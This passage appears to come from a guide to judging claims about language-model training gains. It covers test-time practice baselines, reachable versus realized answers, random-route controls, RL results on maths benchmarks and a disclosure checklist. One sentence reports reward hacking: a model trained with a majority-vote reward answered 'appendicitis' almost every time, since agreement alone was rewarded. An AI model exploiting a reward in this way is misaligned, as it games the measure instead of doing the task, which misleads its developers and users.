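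Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with the task, not better reasoning. Their experiment can't quite establish that, because the practice they give base models is itself 300 steps of reinforcement learning on maths. A base model that catches up may have become familiar with the format, or may have learned the same reasoning habits as the models it caught up with. It is safer to conclude that this short procedure can reproduce most of the advantage, which may be enough for a team deciding whether an expensive training run was worthwhile.

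For a 0.6B model on GSM8K, ordinary evaluation took 19 minutes and the whole procedure took 126 minutes, 6.6 times as long. Supervised practice took 32 times as long. The method can also fail. Majority voting doesn't suit code, because two correct programs rarely match. On a benchmark of medical diagnoses, a model that skipped the labelled example learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its replies, because the reward required only that its answers agree with each other. Shao and colleagues found that both one-example training and majority voting on test questions often failed on models outside the Qwen family. So if a baseline doesn't catch up, the evaluator should first check that the practice worked.

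### Look for the new answers in the old model

A trained model may solve new questions, or it may more reliably give answers that its baseline produced only now and then. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, separate the two question by question. A question is realized if the model's normal procedure answers it correctly. It is reachable if a specified search finds the correct answer within K attempts. For n questions,

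D = (number of realized questions) ÷ n

O(K) = (number of reachable questions) ÷ n

D is the ordinary score. O(K), like the oracle score for routers, needs the answer key to pick the correct attempt. Reachability also depends on the search, the temperature and K, so the model may still be able to produce an answer that the search didn't find.

A large K makes the definition easy to meet. A model that gives the right answer in 1% of attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of giving it at least once in 200.

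#### The random-route control

Li and colleagues first applied the distinction to layer routing, which leaves a model's weights alone but changes which layers run. Search methods can find a route tailored to each question that gives the correct answer, and the resulting scores look like hidden ability. As a control, the researchers tried random routes with the same number of attempts and the same scoring. Random routes matched or beat the structured searches in all 43 combinations of model and task, after the researchers excluded three in which the output format had collapsed.

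The improvement came from trying many routes and using the answer key to choose among them. On ARC-Challenge, the best of 200 random routes beat the unmodified model by 33.7 points. A majority vote over 16 random routes, which needs no answer key, scored 2.0 points below the unmodified model, and a trained router scored 0.1 above it. As with the router oracles, lucky guesses inflate best-of-many scores on multiple-choice questions, so finding a route to the right answer is stronger evidence on open-ended questions.

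They also found one reason a model may not give an answer it knows: one component can interfere with its expression. Models sometimes ranked the correct option first but wrote a different one. Switching off a single block of the network repaired 68% to 92% of these failures in six cases, and broke at most 12% of the answers in a separate set that had been correct.

#### What reinforcement learning changed

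For the main comparison, Li and colleagues tested models before and after training on DART-Math, a set of maths problems. The first two rows use 300 questions and 200 attempts, and the other two use 150 questions and 64 attempts.

| Training | Ordinary score (%) | Reachable (%) | Change in reachable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, from Qwen2.5-32B | 55.0 → 69.7 | 96.0 → 82.7 | −40 |
| SimpleRL-Zero, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.3 → 80.3 | 94.0 → 93.3 | −2 |
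| RLVR on maths, from an OLMo base model | 12.7 → 25.3 | 74.0 → 60.7 | −20 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, same OLMo model | 12.7 → 62.0 | 74.0 → 82.0 | +12 |

DAPO's ordinary score rose by 14.7 points while its reachable share fell by 13.3. The fall isn't due to too few attempts, at least up to 400. When half of the questions were tested with twice as many attempts, the trained model's reachable share stayed at 85.3%, while the base model's rose from 95.3% to 96.0%.

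Across DAPO and SimpleRL on DART-Math and GSM8K, training led the model to answer 11 to 68 new questions per comparison and to lose 6 to 24 it had answered before. The base model could already reach all the new answers. Training worked best on questions that the base model often got right. Of the questions it had solved in more than 35% of attempts but did not answer normally, the trained model answered 85% to 92% normally.

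The evidence that DAPO lost some answers is stronger than the evidence that it gained none. Its base model already reached 96.0% of the DART-Math questions, so training could have shown an expansion on only 12 of the 300. The last row of the table shows that the measure can detect an expansion when there is room for one.

The lost answers may not reflect a loss of knowledge, either. Hu and colleagues suspected that a model trained from the same base had learned to give only whole numbers. A model with that habit could fail all 200 attempts at a question with a fractional answer. Reading the replies to the 40 questions would help settle whether that happened here.

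#### How much a shared prompt explains

Each trained model had its own prompt format, so Li and colleagues also tested the trained models with the base model's prompt. They used questions that the base model could answer but normally didn't. On GSM8K, the trained model answered 58 of 125 such questions with its own prompt and 24 with the base model's. On DART-Math, it answered 24 of 85 with its own prompt and 12 with the base model's. Changing the prompt therefore preserved 41% of the new answers on GSM8K and 50% on DART-Math.

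The format explains much but not all of the gain. The gain that remained under the shared prompt probably underestimates the weights' contribution, since that prompt may not suit the trained model.

#### Why studies disagree

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) had found a similar pattern earlier, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt but lost to them with 256. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss of variety, but they stopped at ten attempts, where a loss of rare answers would hardly show. In their figures, DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, while the lead of s1.1-7B, which had supervised training on a stronger model's reasoning, grew from 5.7 to 13.5.

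A gain can still be useful even if the old model could already produce the right answer in some of its replies. A user who asks once gets one reply, and DAPO's reply is right 14.7 percentage points more often. The developer should call this greater reliability, and should check whether sampling several replies from the old model and taking a vote would improve accuracy as much.

### What a report should disclose

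- The exact versions of both models, with at least one complete input for each, including special tokens.
- The decoding settings, length cap, evaluation software and hardware.
- The number of runs, the mean and standard deviation, and the value of one question in points.
- How the evaluator chose each model's prompt, and both models' scores under every shared prompt.
- The answer extractor, and the share of each model's replies that it could read.
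- The result of any placebo training and the model families it covered, or a statement that nobody ran one.
- Any practice that the models received before the test, with the data and number of steps.
- For claims of new ability, the search method, number of attempts and temperature, with counts of questions gained and lost.
- All replies from both models, in a form that others can re-score.
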